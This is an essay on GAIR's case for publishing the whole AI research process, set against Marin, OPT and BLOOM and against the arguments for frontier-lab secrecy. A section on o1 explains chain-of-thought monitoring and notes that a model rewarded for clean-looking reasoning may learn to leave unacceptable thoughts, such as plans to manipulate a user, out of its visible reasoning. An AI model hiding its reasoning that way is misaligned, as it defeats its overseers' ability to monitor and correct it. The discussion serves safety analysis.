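# GAIR's open-science philosophy and the debate over transparent AI research

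## GAIR's case for publishing the whole research process

The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) is a Shanghai research group led by Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2024 the group has argued that AI researchers should publish how they did their work, including the guesses, interim data and failures, as well as the final result. By contrast, the companies that build the most capable models mostly sell access to them and keep the training methods private.

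On its code page, GAIR describes itself as part of SII, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, "with joint effort from SJTU" (Shanghai Jiao Tong University). SII trains students, does research and incubates start-ups. In 2024, GAIR's authors listed the university as their affiliation and thanked SII for a place to hold discussions; by 2026, they listed SII first. The change is relevant to GAIR's later argument, which depends on access to a lot of computing power.

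### Levels of openness

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large corpus. Developers then refine the model through supervised fine-tuning, which uses example questions with the desired responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A developer can release the weights but disclose almost nothing about these stages, so "open" can mean several different things.

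| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access only | Answers, through an app or a programming interface | GPT, Claude, Gemini |
| Open weights | The trained model itself, to download and run | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Fully open | The weights with the training data, code and training records | OLMo |
| Process openness | All of that, plus hypotheses, reasons for decisions and failed experiments | What GAIR asks for |

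Open-weight models can be very capable. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* names two Chinese releases, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful so far. Many people call such models open source. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, reserves that term for models whose weights, code and data are all public, though it treats the difference between open-weight and open-source as a matter of degree.

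GAIR is interested in the step from the third level to the fourth. Another team could in principle rebuild a fully open model from its data and code, but still could not tell why the developers chose one mixture of data over another, or which mixtures they tried and dropped. In *DAVINCI-LLM*, GAIR's report on pretraining its own model, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore list "scientific process" separately from model files and data when they compare developers. They credit the developers of OLMo 3, a fully open model, with publishing experiments on their pretraining choices, but not with publishing negative results.

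### The o1 replication and the four reasons

GAIR developed its position in response to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on September 12, 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI disclosed neither the training data nor the details of the method, and it hid the full chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. Outsiders could study eight worked examples that OpenAI had posted. GAIR's researchers searched them for clues, counting how often words such as "wait" and "alternatively" appeared. The longest example, a mathematics problem, was 18,751 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.

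*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first report on this effort, covers the 26 days to October 8. Despite the title, the authors say they were not trying to match o1's performance, which they thought extremely hard with the information and resources they had. Their stated mission was to document their exploration, although they also presented journey learning, a method of training on solutions that contain wrong turns and corrections. By this standard, a replication that falls well short of o1 can still succeed if other people learn from it. The standard also makes it rather hard for the project to fail, and the case for its success then depends on the quality of the record.

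GAIR also argues that publishing the whole process would help researchers themselves. AI projects often take a team six months or longer, and the team shares little during that time. Researchers wait a long time for recognition, which the authors think causes anxiety and reduces motivation, and big teams obscure who did what. The authors argue that running reports would bring feedback and credit sooner, but they offer no survey or comparison to show this. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, independently supports the complaint about credit. He also objects to enormous author lists that hide individual work, and names the people behind Marin's latest model one by one.

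GAIR's second argument is that openness helps the whole field progress. If a team shares its tools, data and setbacks, others can avoid the same pitfalls. GAIR also holds that an honest account of failure often teaches more than a success story.

The third and most unusual reason is that a full record of research, with the motives for each decision and the sources of each idea, could serve as training data for AI systems that do science. This applies journey learning to research itself. Just as a model may learn mathematics better from solutions that include mistakes, a future AI scientist may learn better from projects that include them. As support, GAIR writes that o1 had validated the approach. But in October 2024 the analogy was a conjecture based on another conjecture, because OpenAI had not said how it trained o1, and GAIR concedes elsewhere in the same report that it lacks the evidence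 to verify its account of how o1's long reasoning works.

GAIR's last reason is public trust. It argues that documenting decisions and discussing their possible effects on society makes development more responsible. The report does little to develop this argument. Its sections cover the project's history, method and future plans, but none covers societal effects.

A table in the report compares a conventional paper with GAIR's "progress report". A conventional paper comes out after the research is finished, focuses on successful outcomes and seldom describes setbacks in detail. A progress report would appear during the work, include interim data and tools, and treat failures as worth reading about. The o1 project was also the first step in a larger program, the Walnut Plan, whose long-term aim is AI that can make scientific discoveries on its own. On the plan's website, GAIR speaks of deep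 thinking at the level of "Newton" and "Einstein", and calls the plan a movement to change scientific culture as well as a research program. This aim explains why the lab cares so much about records, which it sees as an input to the AI it hopes to build.

### What a published failure is worth

Qin and colleagues sum up the benefit to the field as a reduction in "the total collective cost of trial-and-error in the world". They do not put a figure on it, but the logic is simple enough to write down:

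*Net saving = (other groups × share that would have tried the dead end and believe the report × cost of the dead end) − cost of writing and reading*

In a hypothetical example, forty other groups work on the same problem. A quarter of them would each spend 20 working days finding out that a certain approach fails, but will skip it if they read a report of the failure and believe it. The report saves them 40 × 0.25 × 20 = 200 days. Writing it takes 10 days, and reading it takes each of the forty groups half a day, or 20 days in total, so the net saving is 170 days.

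The result depends heavily on the share of groups that would have tried the failed approach. If only one in forty would have, the report saves 20 days of work but takes up 30. Publishing failures is therefore most useful when many teams are pursuing the same goal, as they were after o1, and when the report reaches them before they have spent the money. That is a real argument for continuous updates over a paper at the end. In the example, the reporting team gives up 10 days and receives none of the 200 saved, so it needs some other reward. This makes GAIR's point about earlier recognition more important than it first seems.

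Now suppose that the approach works but a bug spoiled the reporting team's trial. Each group that adopted the method would have gained 80 days for the same 20 days of effort, a net gain of 60. If ten groups believe the report and don't try the method, they lose 600 days in total, or 630 including the time spent writing and reading the report. On these invented figures, the average benefit of publishing dead ends falls to zero once about 21 percent of the reports are wrong. A single skeptical group could limit the damage by repeating the trial and publishing the result.

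Marin's records contain a case of this kind. While training a model with 32 billion parameters (weights), the team ran into sudden spikes in the loss, the measure of prediction error. One fix they tried was switching to Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), but the run deteriorated and they abandoned it. Marin published the failure with the caveat that Muon probably needed more tuning in that setting. The caveat was sound, since *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists Muon as the base optimizer for the project's much larger next flagship. Without the detail Marin published around the result, a reader could have wrongly concluded that Muon was a dead end. A list of failures without such detail could do more harm than publishing nothing.

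### Computing power and the freedom to publish

By March 2026 GAIR had extended its case from reasoning to pretraining and added an argument about institutions. Qin and colleagues describe a paradox in which companies have the computing power for large-scale pretraining but face commercial pressure to deploy quickly and disclose little, while universities are free to publish but lack the computing power. Even OLMo, which they call well funded, runs into limits of scale and has trouble keeping key staff. GAIR claims to have both the resources and the freedom, and places its model, daVinci-LLM, in this "unexplored intersection". The model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the team ran more than 200 ablations, experiments that change or remove one component to measure its effect. SII announced it as the most transparent large language model in the world, under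 the motto "open source ≠ transparent".

The intersection was not that empty, because Marin had finished its 32-billion-parameter model, trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens, before daVinci-LLM appeared. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, Marin's final run took between eight and nine times as much computation as GAIR's. GAIR's transparency table compares daVinci-LLM with Llama 3, Qwen 3, YuLan and OLMo 3, but omits Marin. GAIR's stronger claim rests on the number of controlled experiments it ran, since a single large run, however well documented, tests few choices in isolation.

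Marin's history nonetheless supports GAIR's diagnosis of universities. Hall recalls that the project had one full-time worker and borrowed machines, and that by the end of the 32-billion-parameter run it was "hitting a wall". It moved to Open Athena, a nonprofit, where the staff grew to ten. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing power for the newest model to a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. In *Meet our team* (Bushwick, 2026), Tim O'Donnell of Open Athena calls the nonprofit a "third space between academia and industry", with a public mandate and resources that few academic labs can obtain. GAIR describes itself in much the same way. Both groups relied on a new kind of institution, which suggests that publishing the whole research process at scale depends on unusual patrons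 at least as much as on researchers' convictions.

### Precedents for the "new paradigm"

The central idea of GAIR's progress report is not new, although GAIR presents the report as a pioneering effort and a new paradigm for research. In 2006 the chemist Jean-Claude Bradley coined the term "open-notebook science" for putting a laboratory's whole notebook online as the work proceeds, including failed experiments.

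Language models have their own precedents, including one from Meta. When Meta released OPT-175B in 2022, a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, it also published the team's notes. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it wanted other researchers to be able to build on the work more easily, and it wrote in a later post that the logbook held details "not easily captured in published papers". Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, puts the logbook at 114 pages and dates the training run from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. He also calculates from the published figures that the model was training for only 52 to 59 percent of that time, a detail that finished papers rarely make clear.

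The OPT release complicates GAIR's account in two ways. First, Meta, a commercial laboratory, did disclose its process, although OPT came two years after GPT-3, so the disclosure gave away little competitive advantage. Second, the levels of openness do not always come in order, since Meta shared its process more freely than its model. Anyone could read the logbook, but researchers had to request access to the largest model and accept a noncommercial license.

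Meta published its log after the run had ended. BigScience, an international collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated, kept public "chronicles" of its training runs in 2021 and 2022 while developing its model BLOOM, and recorded instabilities and restarts as they occurred. That comes close to the real-time account that GAIR proposed in October 2024. GAIR's additions were to apply the practice to reasoning models, to propose that such reports accompany or replace the ordinary paper, and to suggest using them to train AI scientists.

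Marin is more a parallel to the o1 report than a precedent for it. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford in 2024 and launched it publicly in 2025, and it was well established by the time GAIR released daVinci-LLM. In *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) proposed extending "open" to the entire scientific process behind a model, which is almost exactly GAIR's position. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open search agents, reports that Marin's definition includes discussions, code, weights, data sources and the results of unsuccessful experiments. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), BLOOM and OLMo had already released logs and checkpoints, but Marin works openly by default rather than treating openness as a step at release.

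Marin files each experiment as a public entry on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where outsiders can comment while the run continues. During the 32-billion-parameter run, some of them told the team it was doomed. In its retrospective on that run, the team also admits that questions from a standard mathematics test had slipped into the training data. This unexpectedly lowered the model's score on the test, because the leaked copies used a different format. The team threw out that stage of training and repeated it with cleaner data.

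Marin went further than GAIR's 2024 format with its 535-billion-parameter model. Open Athena published a forecast of the model's score on a standard benchmark, extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller, and then let anyone watch the training live until it ended on November 5, 2026. Dial reports that Marin's two previous large runs each came within 1 percent of their target. Researchers who write a research diary afterward, as GAIR's did for its first report, already know the result when they choose which failures to include. Making a forecast in public addresses this weakness.

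## What GAIR disclosed and what it held back

GAIR's first o1 report describes its main method from beginning to end but gives much less information about the attempts the team set aside.

### How journey learning works

GAIR calls ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions "shortcut learning", in which a model sees only the direct route from question to answer. Journey learning adds the mistakes and corrections, and GAIR calls a solution that includes them a "long thought". OpenAI had posted only eight examples, so Qin and colleagues had to create their own.

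GAIR's researchers first built a tree of possible solutions to each problem. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B, an open-weight 7-billion-parameter model, to write solutions as numbered lines so that it could produce one step at a time. The model proposed several first steps, then several continuations of each, until every branch reached an answer or a maximum depth. With three continuations per step and ten levels, a full tree has 88,572 steps.

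The team therefore pruned bad branches along the way with a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a solution and not only the final answer. If just three steps survive at each level, the tree needs at most 90. The first scorer, a public model called Math-Shepherd, struggled with hard problems, and the team replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. On a set of grade-school mathematics solutions, o1-mini reached an F1 score of 0.855 against 0.734 for Math-Shepherd. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.)

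Next, an algorithm walked through the pruned tree depth first, following one branch to its end before trying another. On its way to a correct answer, it could follow a wrong branch to a dead end and return, but the team allowed this only once at each correct step. The team then joined the steps into a draft, with an explanation of each error. Models trained on these drafts did poorly, so the team had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rewrite them to flow better while keeping the wrong turns and corrections.

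Finally, the team fine-tuned one copy of its model on 327 of the finished long thoughts and a second copy on 327 shortcut solutions from the same trees. Both copies had already gone through a first round of ordinary fine-tuning. The team ran the comparison twice, using a different dataset for that first round each time. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

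| First-round data | After first round | After 327 shortcuts | After 327 long thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel (120,000 examples) | 37.2% | 38.6% | 47.0% |
| PRM800K (6,998 examples) | 29.0% | 34.8% | 42.8% |

One sample answer shows the behavior GAIR wanted. The problem was to find two unknown coefficients in a product of polynomials. The trained model made an arithmetic slip, got −3.5 for one of them, and tested that value in the remaining equations. It accepted the first equation, even though it amounted to −16 = −17. When the second came out as 6 = 7, the model wrote "Wait a second", went back and reached the right answer.

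Journey learning beat shortcut learning by 42 problems in one comparison and 40 in the other, a gap too large to attribute to a lucky choice of test problems. The cause of the gain is less clear. Qin and colleagues say that GPT-4o rewrote the long thoughts but do not mention it rewriting the shortcuts. If the shortcuts were taken from the tree without rewriting, the two training sets differed in at least three ways: the wrong turns, the length of the text and the rewriting by a much stronger model. A third set, of shortcuts rewritten by GPT-4o, would have helped to separate these effects. GAIR called journey learning the most crucial component of o1's technology that it had decoded, but the experiment shows only that these changes together helped a small model.

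GAIR disclosed that it used o1-mini and GPT-4o, but relying on these models limits what others can do with the recipe, because OpenAI controls access to both and has not published how it trained them.

### Which failures came with data

The tree was one of four ways in which the team tried to produce long thoughts. In another, the model itself chose whether to continue, backtrack, reflect or stop. A third used a debate between two models, one reasoning and the other criticizing. In the fourth, people wrote down their complete thought process, including each change of mind. Qin and colleagues give each of these other three methods a paragraph, and add some practical advice for human annotators, but report no scores for them.

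The team gave numbers for a few setbacks. Math-Shepherd's F1 score shows its weakness. The team also reported a disappointing final stage, in which it trained the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to make it favor the right ones. This added 0.2 points in one comparison and 1.2 in the other. But the team described the failure of the raw drafts, which led it to have GPT-4o rewrite them, only as "suboptimal performance".

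GAIR argued that sharing its work would save other people time, but it gave the debate method only one paragraph. A group considering the method can't tell from that paragraph whether the method failed, by how much, or whether the team ran out of time. GAIR planned more work on multi-agent methods, which suggests that it did not regard this one as a dead end.

### Promised materials and "real-time" reporting

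In the same report, GAIR promised four kinds of resources. Some of them were already in the report itself.

| Promised in October 2024 | What GAIR made available |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses about o1 and a map of the team's exploration | Both, in the report, with a timeline and a list of 36 steps (some of them only planned) |
| Insights and positive outcomes from trial and error | Some, in the report |
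| Records of the team's thinking, including presentations and brainstorming sessions | None listed on the project page |
| Early results, experimental data and the annotation platform | Results and a dataset of long thoughts, but no platform listed |

According to the project's code page, Qin and colleagues released the dataset on October 16, 2024, a week after the report. The only later updates listed there are two more reports. In May 2026, nineteen months after the dataset's release, the page still said that more resources "will be available soon". In July 2026, GAIR's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed five interactive tools. All five dated from before o1's announcement, and none was the annotation platform. GAIR may have put the missing items elsewhere, but the project page doesn't point to them. The presentations and brainstorming records are a significant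 gap, because they would have come closest to the record of motives and ideas that GAIR wants for training AI scientists.

The three reports came out on October 9 and November 22, 2024, and January 14, 2025. This was quick by academic standards, especially for a core team made up mainly of undergraduates and first-year doctoral students. The first report appeared 27 days after OpenAI announced o1, early enough for other groups to change their plans. But "real-time" overstates the pace of papers published six to eight weeks apart. Each report described work the team had already done, and unlike BigScience and Marin, GAIR kept no public log between reports.

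The project also changed direction between reports. In October, GAIR planned a third, larger round of building long thoughts from trees, but the November report was about a much simpler method.

### Distillation and OpenAI's terms

That method was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, Zhen Huang, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1. They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

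| Model | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GAIR's distilled model | 13 |
| o1-preview | 12 |
| o1-mini | 21 |

The claim in the subtitle, "Surpassing O1-preview through Simple Distillation", rests on a lead of one problem, and o1-mini scored well above both models. Still, the result is striking for so little technical effort. GAIR's first report focused on trees, scorers and search, but simply training on o1's outputs brought its model level with o1-preview on this test. GAIR also reported tests of safety and factual accuracy.

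GAIR published the result as a warning. It believed that many groups were distilling o1 without saying so, which made their models look like independent technical progress. It argued that distillation limits progress because a distilled model can't easily surpass its teacher. It also worried that students may learn to chase quick performance gains instead of learning to reason from first principles. The subtitle, "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson?", refers to this concern.

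Unlike the groups it criticized, GAIR admitted to distillation, but it did not fully disclose how it was done. It acknowledged the omission in a footnote, explaining that OpenAI's terms of use prevented full disclosure. As a result, the report that most directly attacks secrecy about distillation leaves out part of its own method, and another team could not repeat the experiment from the text alone. Even a lab that is willing to publish its methods may be restricted by a company whose model it used.

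### The Technical Transparency Index

In the same report, GAIR proposed the Technical Transparency Index, a checklist of yes-or-no questions for measuring the openness of attempts to replicate o1. The questions are worth 100 points in total, and an attempt earns the points for each item its developers have disclosed or released.

GAIR scored the attempts itself, giving Part 2 a score of 79 out of 100 and the rival projects between 0 and 33. GAIR calls its result "perfect", but Part 2 got only 12 of the 29 points for open resources, which people could have downloaded and used. Those items account for 17 of the 21 points it lost.

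The large gap between GAIR and its rivals probably reflects a real difference, since anyone can check the answers to several questions on such a list. But GAIR chose the questions, set their weights and scored its own work. The yes-or-no format also gives a brief mention the same credit as a thorough account. This is a serious weakness in an index of process openness, because the usefulness of a published failure depends heavily on detail. The format also helps explain how a report with an acknowledged gap in its central method could score 79.

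### Small datasets

GAIR's later work on reasoning used small training sets. In Part 3, published in January 2025, the team applied long reasoning to medical questions and reported gains of 6 to 11 percent from 500 training examples. LIMO ("less is more for reasoning"), a paper from the same year, follows the same principle. GAIR has posted the second version of its dataset, which has 800 rows, on Hugging Face.

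Small datasets suit GAIR's philosophy because they are easy to share, and someone can read one in full and see exactly what went into the model. By January 2026 the lab's Hugging Face page listed 24 datasets. GAIR has a strong record of releasing finished products like these, clearly better than its record of releasing presentations and abandoned attempts. The philosophy was harder to apply to pretraining, since nobody can read trillions of tokens.

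### daVinci-LLM's experiments

In 2026, GAIR published more evidence about its decisions for daVinci-LLM than it had for the o1 project. The report, by Qin and colleagues, includes an ablation and a table or graph for most of the major choices.

Several of these experiments concern how much to process the data. Filtering out poor code with a language model instead of fixed rules raised the average score by only 0.27 points, which might well be noise. Having a language model rewrite mathematical web pages into cleaner explanations raised the score on MATH from 38 to 45, but the overall average by just 0.56. The team also varied the share of question-and-answer pairs in the mixture from 10 to 100 percent. Early in the second stage of training, code scores collapsed once the share went above 30 percent. Later in that stage, the model improved even at 70 percent. These results are useful to other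 developers, and they include the settings that did badly.

GAIR refers readers to one chapter of the report for the full details of its 200-plus ablations, but by a rough count that chapter identifies only a few dozen configurations. It describes the experiments that shaped the final recipe, and readers have to take most of the others on trust.

GAIR drew a large conclusion from one weak result. For the first 4 trillion tokens, web text made up 68.2 percent of the training data. The team then cut it to 55.4 percent in favor of code and science, and scores in both areas rose faster. Near 6 trillion tokens, the gains slowed again. The team tried shifting the mixture further, to 51.4 percent web text, 13.6 percent code, 13.6 percent mathematics and 21.4 percent other science, but this brought only marginal improvements. In a competing trial from the same starting point, the team made question-and-answer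 pairs 30 percent of the mixture, and the model did much better. GAIR concluded that adjusting the proportions of ordinary text has an inherent limit, and that further progress requires data in a new format.

The published figures allow a less sweeping explanation. The first shift removed almost 13 percentage points of web text, but the second removed only 4. The first also coincided with a change in the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) from constant to gradually falling, which GAIR found helpful in later training. In the final recipe, the stage that introduced question-and-answer pairs cut web text to 10 percent. If the competing trial used the same mixture, it changed the proportions of ordinary text far more than the trial it beat. A small extra shift did little, but a larger one might have done more. People outside the lab can raise this objection only because GAIR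 gives the exact proportions of the failed mixture in a footnote.

In the report's main result, daVinci-LLM averaged 51.72 across 19 benchmarks, against 51.65 for OLMo 3 7B, which has more than twice as many parameters. But OLMo 3 scored higher on 14 of the 19. The tie depends on MATH, where daVinci-LLM scored 62.8 and OLMo 3 scored 39.6. Without that benchmark, OLMo 3 would lead by 52.3 to 51.1.

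The training data GAIR described may help explain the high MATH score. The second stage of training drew on 138 billion tokens of mathematics solutions that a stronger model wrote for questions from benchmarks including MATH and GSM8K. Benchmarks like these have separate training questions, so this doesn't mean the test leaked, but the material was probably very close to the test in style and content. It can't be the whole explanation, since daVinci-LLM trailed OLMo 3 on GSM8K. The overall result is still good for a model of its size, although Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.83.

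### Was it the most transparent model?

SII's claim that daVinci-LLM was the most transparent large language model in the world depends on what GAIR released. On the model's code page in April 2026, Qin and colleagues listed the final model, all the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), more than 7.5 trillion tokens of training data and the technical report. Developers of open-weight models usually release far less. But Qin and colleagues marked the integrated pipeline for data processing, training and evaluation as "Coming soon", although the March report had described the processing code and the evaluation suite as public. At the end of May, GAIR's Hugging Face page for the model, *davinci-llm-model*, described the pipeline as "publicly documented", which is a weaker claim. The page also showed 27 downloads in the previous month, so few outsiders were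 using the release.

The other support for SII's claim is the report's twelve-criterion transparency table. As with the earlier index, GAIR chose the criteria and awarded the marks. GAIR's lead over OLMo 3 comes mainly from the rows on scientific process, such as "decision transparency" and "negative results". Anyone can check whether a developer has released its weights, but how well it has explained its decisions is a matter of opinion. The mark for negative results is especially easy to disprove, because a single failed experiment in OLMo 3's public records would contradict "not disclosed". The omission of Marin matters more, because a claim to be the most transparent in the world has to hold when Marin is included.

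Even a complete release would leave part of daVinci-LLM's origins obscure. GAIR used two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to clean up, expand or generate about 1.5 trillion tokens of its data, roughly a fifth of the total pool. In its own table, GAIR marks Qwen 3's scientific process as undisclosed. Other teams can download both models and repeat the work with the prompts GAIR published, which makes this recipe more durable than the one that needed o1-mini and GPT-4o. But they can't trace what the two models were trained on, or which of the models' errors and tendencies passed into daVinci-LLM's training data.

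## Why frontier laboratories withhold reasoning methods

OpenAI explained why it hid o1's chain of thought in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the same post that GAIR searched for clues. The post also disclosed some results and methods. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of problems on the 2024 AIME contest with one attempt per problem, 83 percent by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring function chose among 1,000. It also described how it picked 50 submissions from a much larger pool for a programming contest. The model scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that it would have averaged 156 with randomly picked submissions. OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't explain how.

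### OpenAI's reasons for hiding the chain of thought

OpenAI named three factors in its decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. It explained only the last at any length.

If a chain of thought faithfully shows how a model reaches its answer, a reader could catch the model planning to manipulate a user. But a model rewarded for acceptable-looking thoughts may learn to leave the unacceptable ones out of the text. OpenAI therefore said that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. It kept the chain of thought from users because the unpolished reasoning might contain things that a company would not want its product to say.

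This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, but it requires restraint in training. A developer could leave the reasoning unpolished and still publish it with a warning. Secrecy helps indirectly, because customers who see ugly reasoning will complain, which gives the company a motive to tidy it up. That justifies hiding the reasoning from ordinary customers, but it is a poor reason to hide it from outside safety researchers, who could help with the monitoring. It doesn't apply to the training method.

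Another part of the same post seems to conflict with this reason. OpenAI reported that putting its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model values. It also reported that the share of safe responses to difficult harmful prompts rose from 71.4 percent for GPT-4o, an earlier model, to 93.4 percent for o1-preview. OpenAI may have taught the model to recall its rules from examples, then avoided rewarding or punishing particular thoughts. It did not say, and outsiders would need details of the training method to find out.

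Monitoring was only a possibility in 2024, but OpenAI has since listed it in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* as one of its layers of defense for AI agents, alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review. This makes it harder to dismiss monitoring as a pretext for secrecy.

User experience is a weaker reason for hiding reasoning. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes that the reasoning of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and he considers this a good reason to separate it from what users normally see. A panel that users can open would achieve that. For the o1 series, OpenAI instead showed a summary written by a model, and trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. It acknowledged that hiding the original reasoning had disadvantages. Someone studying how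 the model recovers from mistakes, as GAIR was, needs to see those mistakes, which a summary may leave out. In August 2026, Ronacher wrote that reasoning traces were "usually hidden from us", although open-weight models revealed them.

### Four things a laboratory can withhold

Hiding a chain of thought is a much narrower decision than keeping a training method secret. A laboratory can also withhold model weights and negative results, and outsiders would need different resources to use each of these.

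| Withheld item | What an outsider could do with it | What the outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, or retrain it to remove safeguards | Hardware to run it |
| Reasoning text | Train another model to imitate it | An existing model and modest computing power |
| Training methods | Build a comparable model | Large computing power, data and skilled staff |
| Negative results | Skip experiments that failed | A research program on the same problem |

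OpenAI began disclosing less about its methods before it had any reasoning text to hide. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, find that research papers documented GPT-3 and GPT-4 in some depth, but that readers have to piece together information about many other versions from model pages, release notes and safety documents. They consider even GPT-3.5 less transparent to researchers than GPT-3. Competition can explain that trend, but the wish to monitor a chain of thought can't.

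### Recovering the cost of research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the economic case for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, when the largest AI companies still published much of their work. Anyone can use an idea once it is public, so a company that publishes may not earn back what it spent on the research. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter therefore accept some temporary monopoly. Customers pay more, but the prospect of monopoly profits encourages companies to invest in new ideas.

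The strength of the cost-recovery argument depends on how long a laboratory stays ahead. Suppose that a laboratory spends $300 million on a new training method, which earns it an extra $50 million a month until rivals catch up. It needs a six-month lead to break even. If rivals would take twelve months to find the method alone but only four months with a published account, the laboratory would make a net $300 million by keeping the method secret and lose $100 million by publishing immediately. But it could publish after eight months and still make $300 million, because rivals would catch up in the twelfth month either way. On these invented figures, the need to recover costs justifies a delay but not permanent secrecy.

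Bostrom also describes incentives to innovate that remain when research is shared openly. Copying takes time and effort, so the inventor usually keeps some lead. Companies do original research partly to stay skilled enough to use other people's ideas. An inventor may also own assets that the idea makes more valuable, such as a frontier laboratory's data centers and customer base. Talented researchers, especially young ones, prefer employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations. This last point resembles GAIR's argument about credit, except that the employer benefits too.

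Bostrom could not say in general whether requiring openness would speed up or slow down progress. He was more confident that a single developer choosing to be more open would plausibly speed it up, at least in theoretical work and improvements to the research process. He made an exception for products that compete directly with commercial ones. A university group such as GAIR depends less on monopoly profits, so it is a fairly good example of a developer whose openness would plausibly speed progress. OpenAI's reasoning methods improve the research process, but they are also the basis of a product it sells.

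Laboratories have the strongest competitive reason to withhold reasoning text, because a rival can train on the worked solutions in it without understanding how the original model learned to write them. GAIR's distillation showed how little effort such copying can take, even though o1's raw reasoning was hidden. Publishing a training method helps a rival less, since the rival still has to pay for the training.

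GAIR argues that reporting failures saves other research groups time. For a company, those groups are competitors, and helping them avoid dead ends helps them catch up. The argument therefore gives a company no commercial reason to publish its failures.

### Misuse, and the difficulty of taking a publication back

A company can't recall a paper that others have read or weights that they have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a chatbot or strengthen its safeguards.

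In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its model GPT-2 because it worried that people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding the model was futile.

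Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison with software is unreliable. Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders because programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user online. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Burglars could use the method, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, which was expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security.

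Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who gains from a publication. It most helps attackers who have the skill to apply the research but wouldn't have discovered it themselves. For a method of training reasoning models, these are organizations that have large computing clusters but lack the know-how. A lone criminal can't do much with the method but could use downloaded weights. The misuse argument is therefore much stronger for withholding weights than for withholding methods, unless the worry is about hostile governments. Publishing a method could still enable misuse indirectly if another developer used it to train a model and then released that model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication often prompts further work that makes an idea easier to use.

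Defenders of openness often reply that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing a method is less harmful if attackers could discover it independently, but they reject this argument because if every group reasoned that way, none would ever hold anything back. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their analysis deliberately leaves out scientific progress, economic growth and public control over research, benefits that they say could justify a publication even when it makes misuse more likely.

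Laboratories can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe list insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools as things researchers can release separately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar approach to weights, proposing levels of release that depend on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. It also reports that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Without one, a laboratory that cites safety sets its own threshold for acceptable risk.

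### Racing and time for safety work

A laboratory's lead also gives it time for safety work. A company that is twelve months ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still release its model first. If publication has cut its lead to two months, the same tests put it four months behind. Bostrom feared that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could shrink leads in this way around the time advanced AI arrives, until any developer whose safety methods caused a delay would lose the race.

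This argument applies to training methods and negative results as well as weights, since all of them help rivals catch up. But it holds only if the leader spends its extra time on safety. A company could instead use that time to extend its lead, and the more it keeps secret, the harder it is for outsiders to tell which it is doing.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few decide the values of a very powerful AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun among the supporters of open models. LeCun considers proprietary control over what people read online a greater short-term danger than any "imagined catastrophe" from open-source AI. Bostrom agreed that openness might make a monopoly on AI's benefits less likely, but he worried more about the other political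 consequences of openness.

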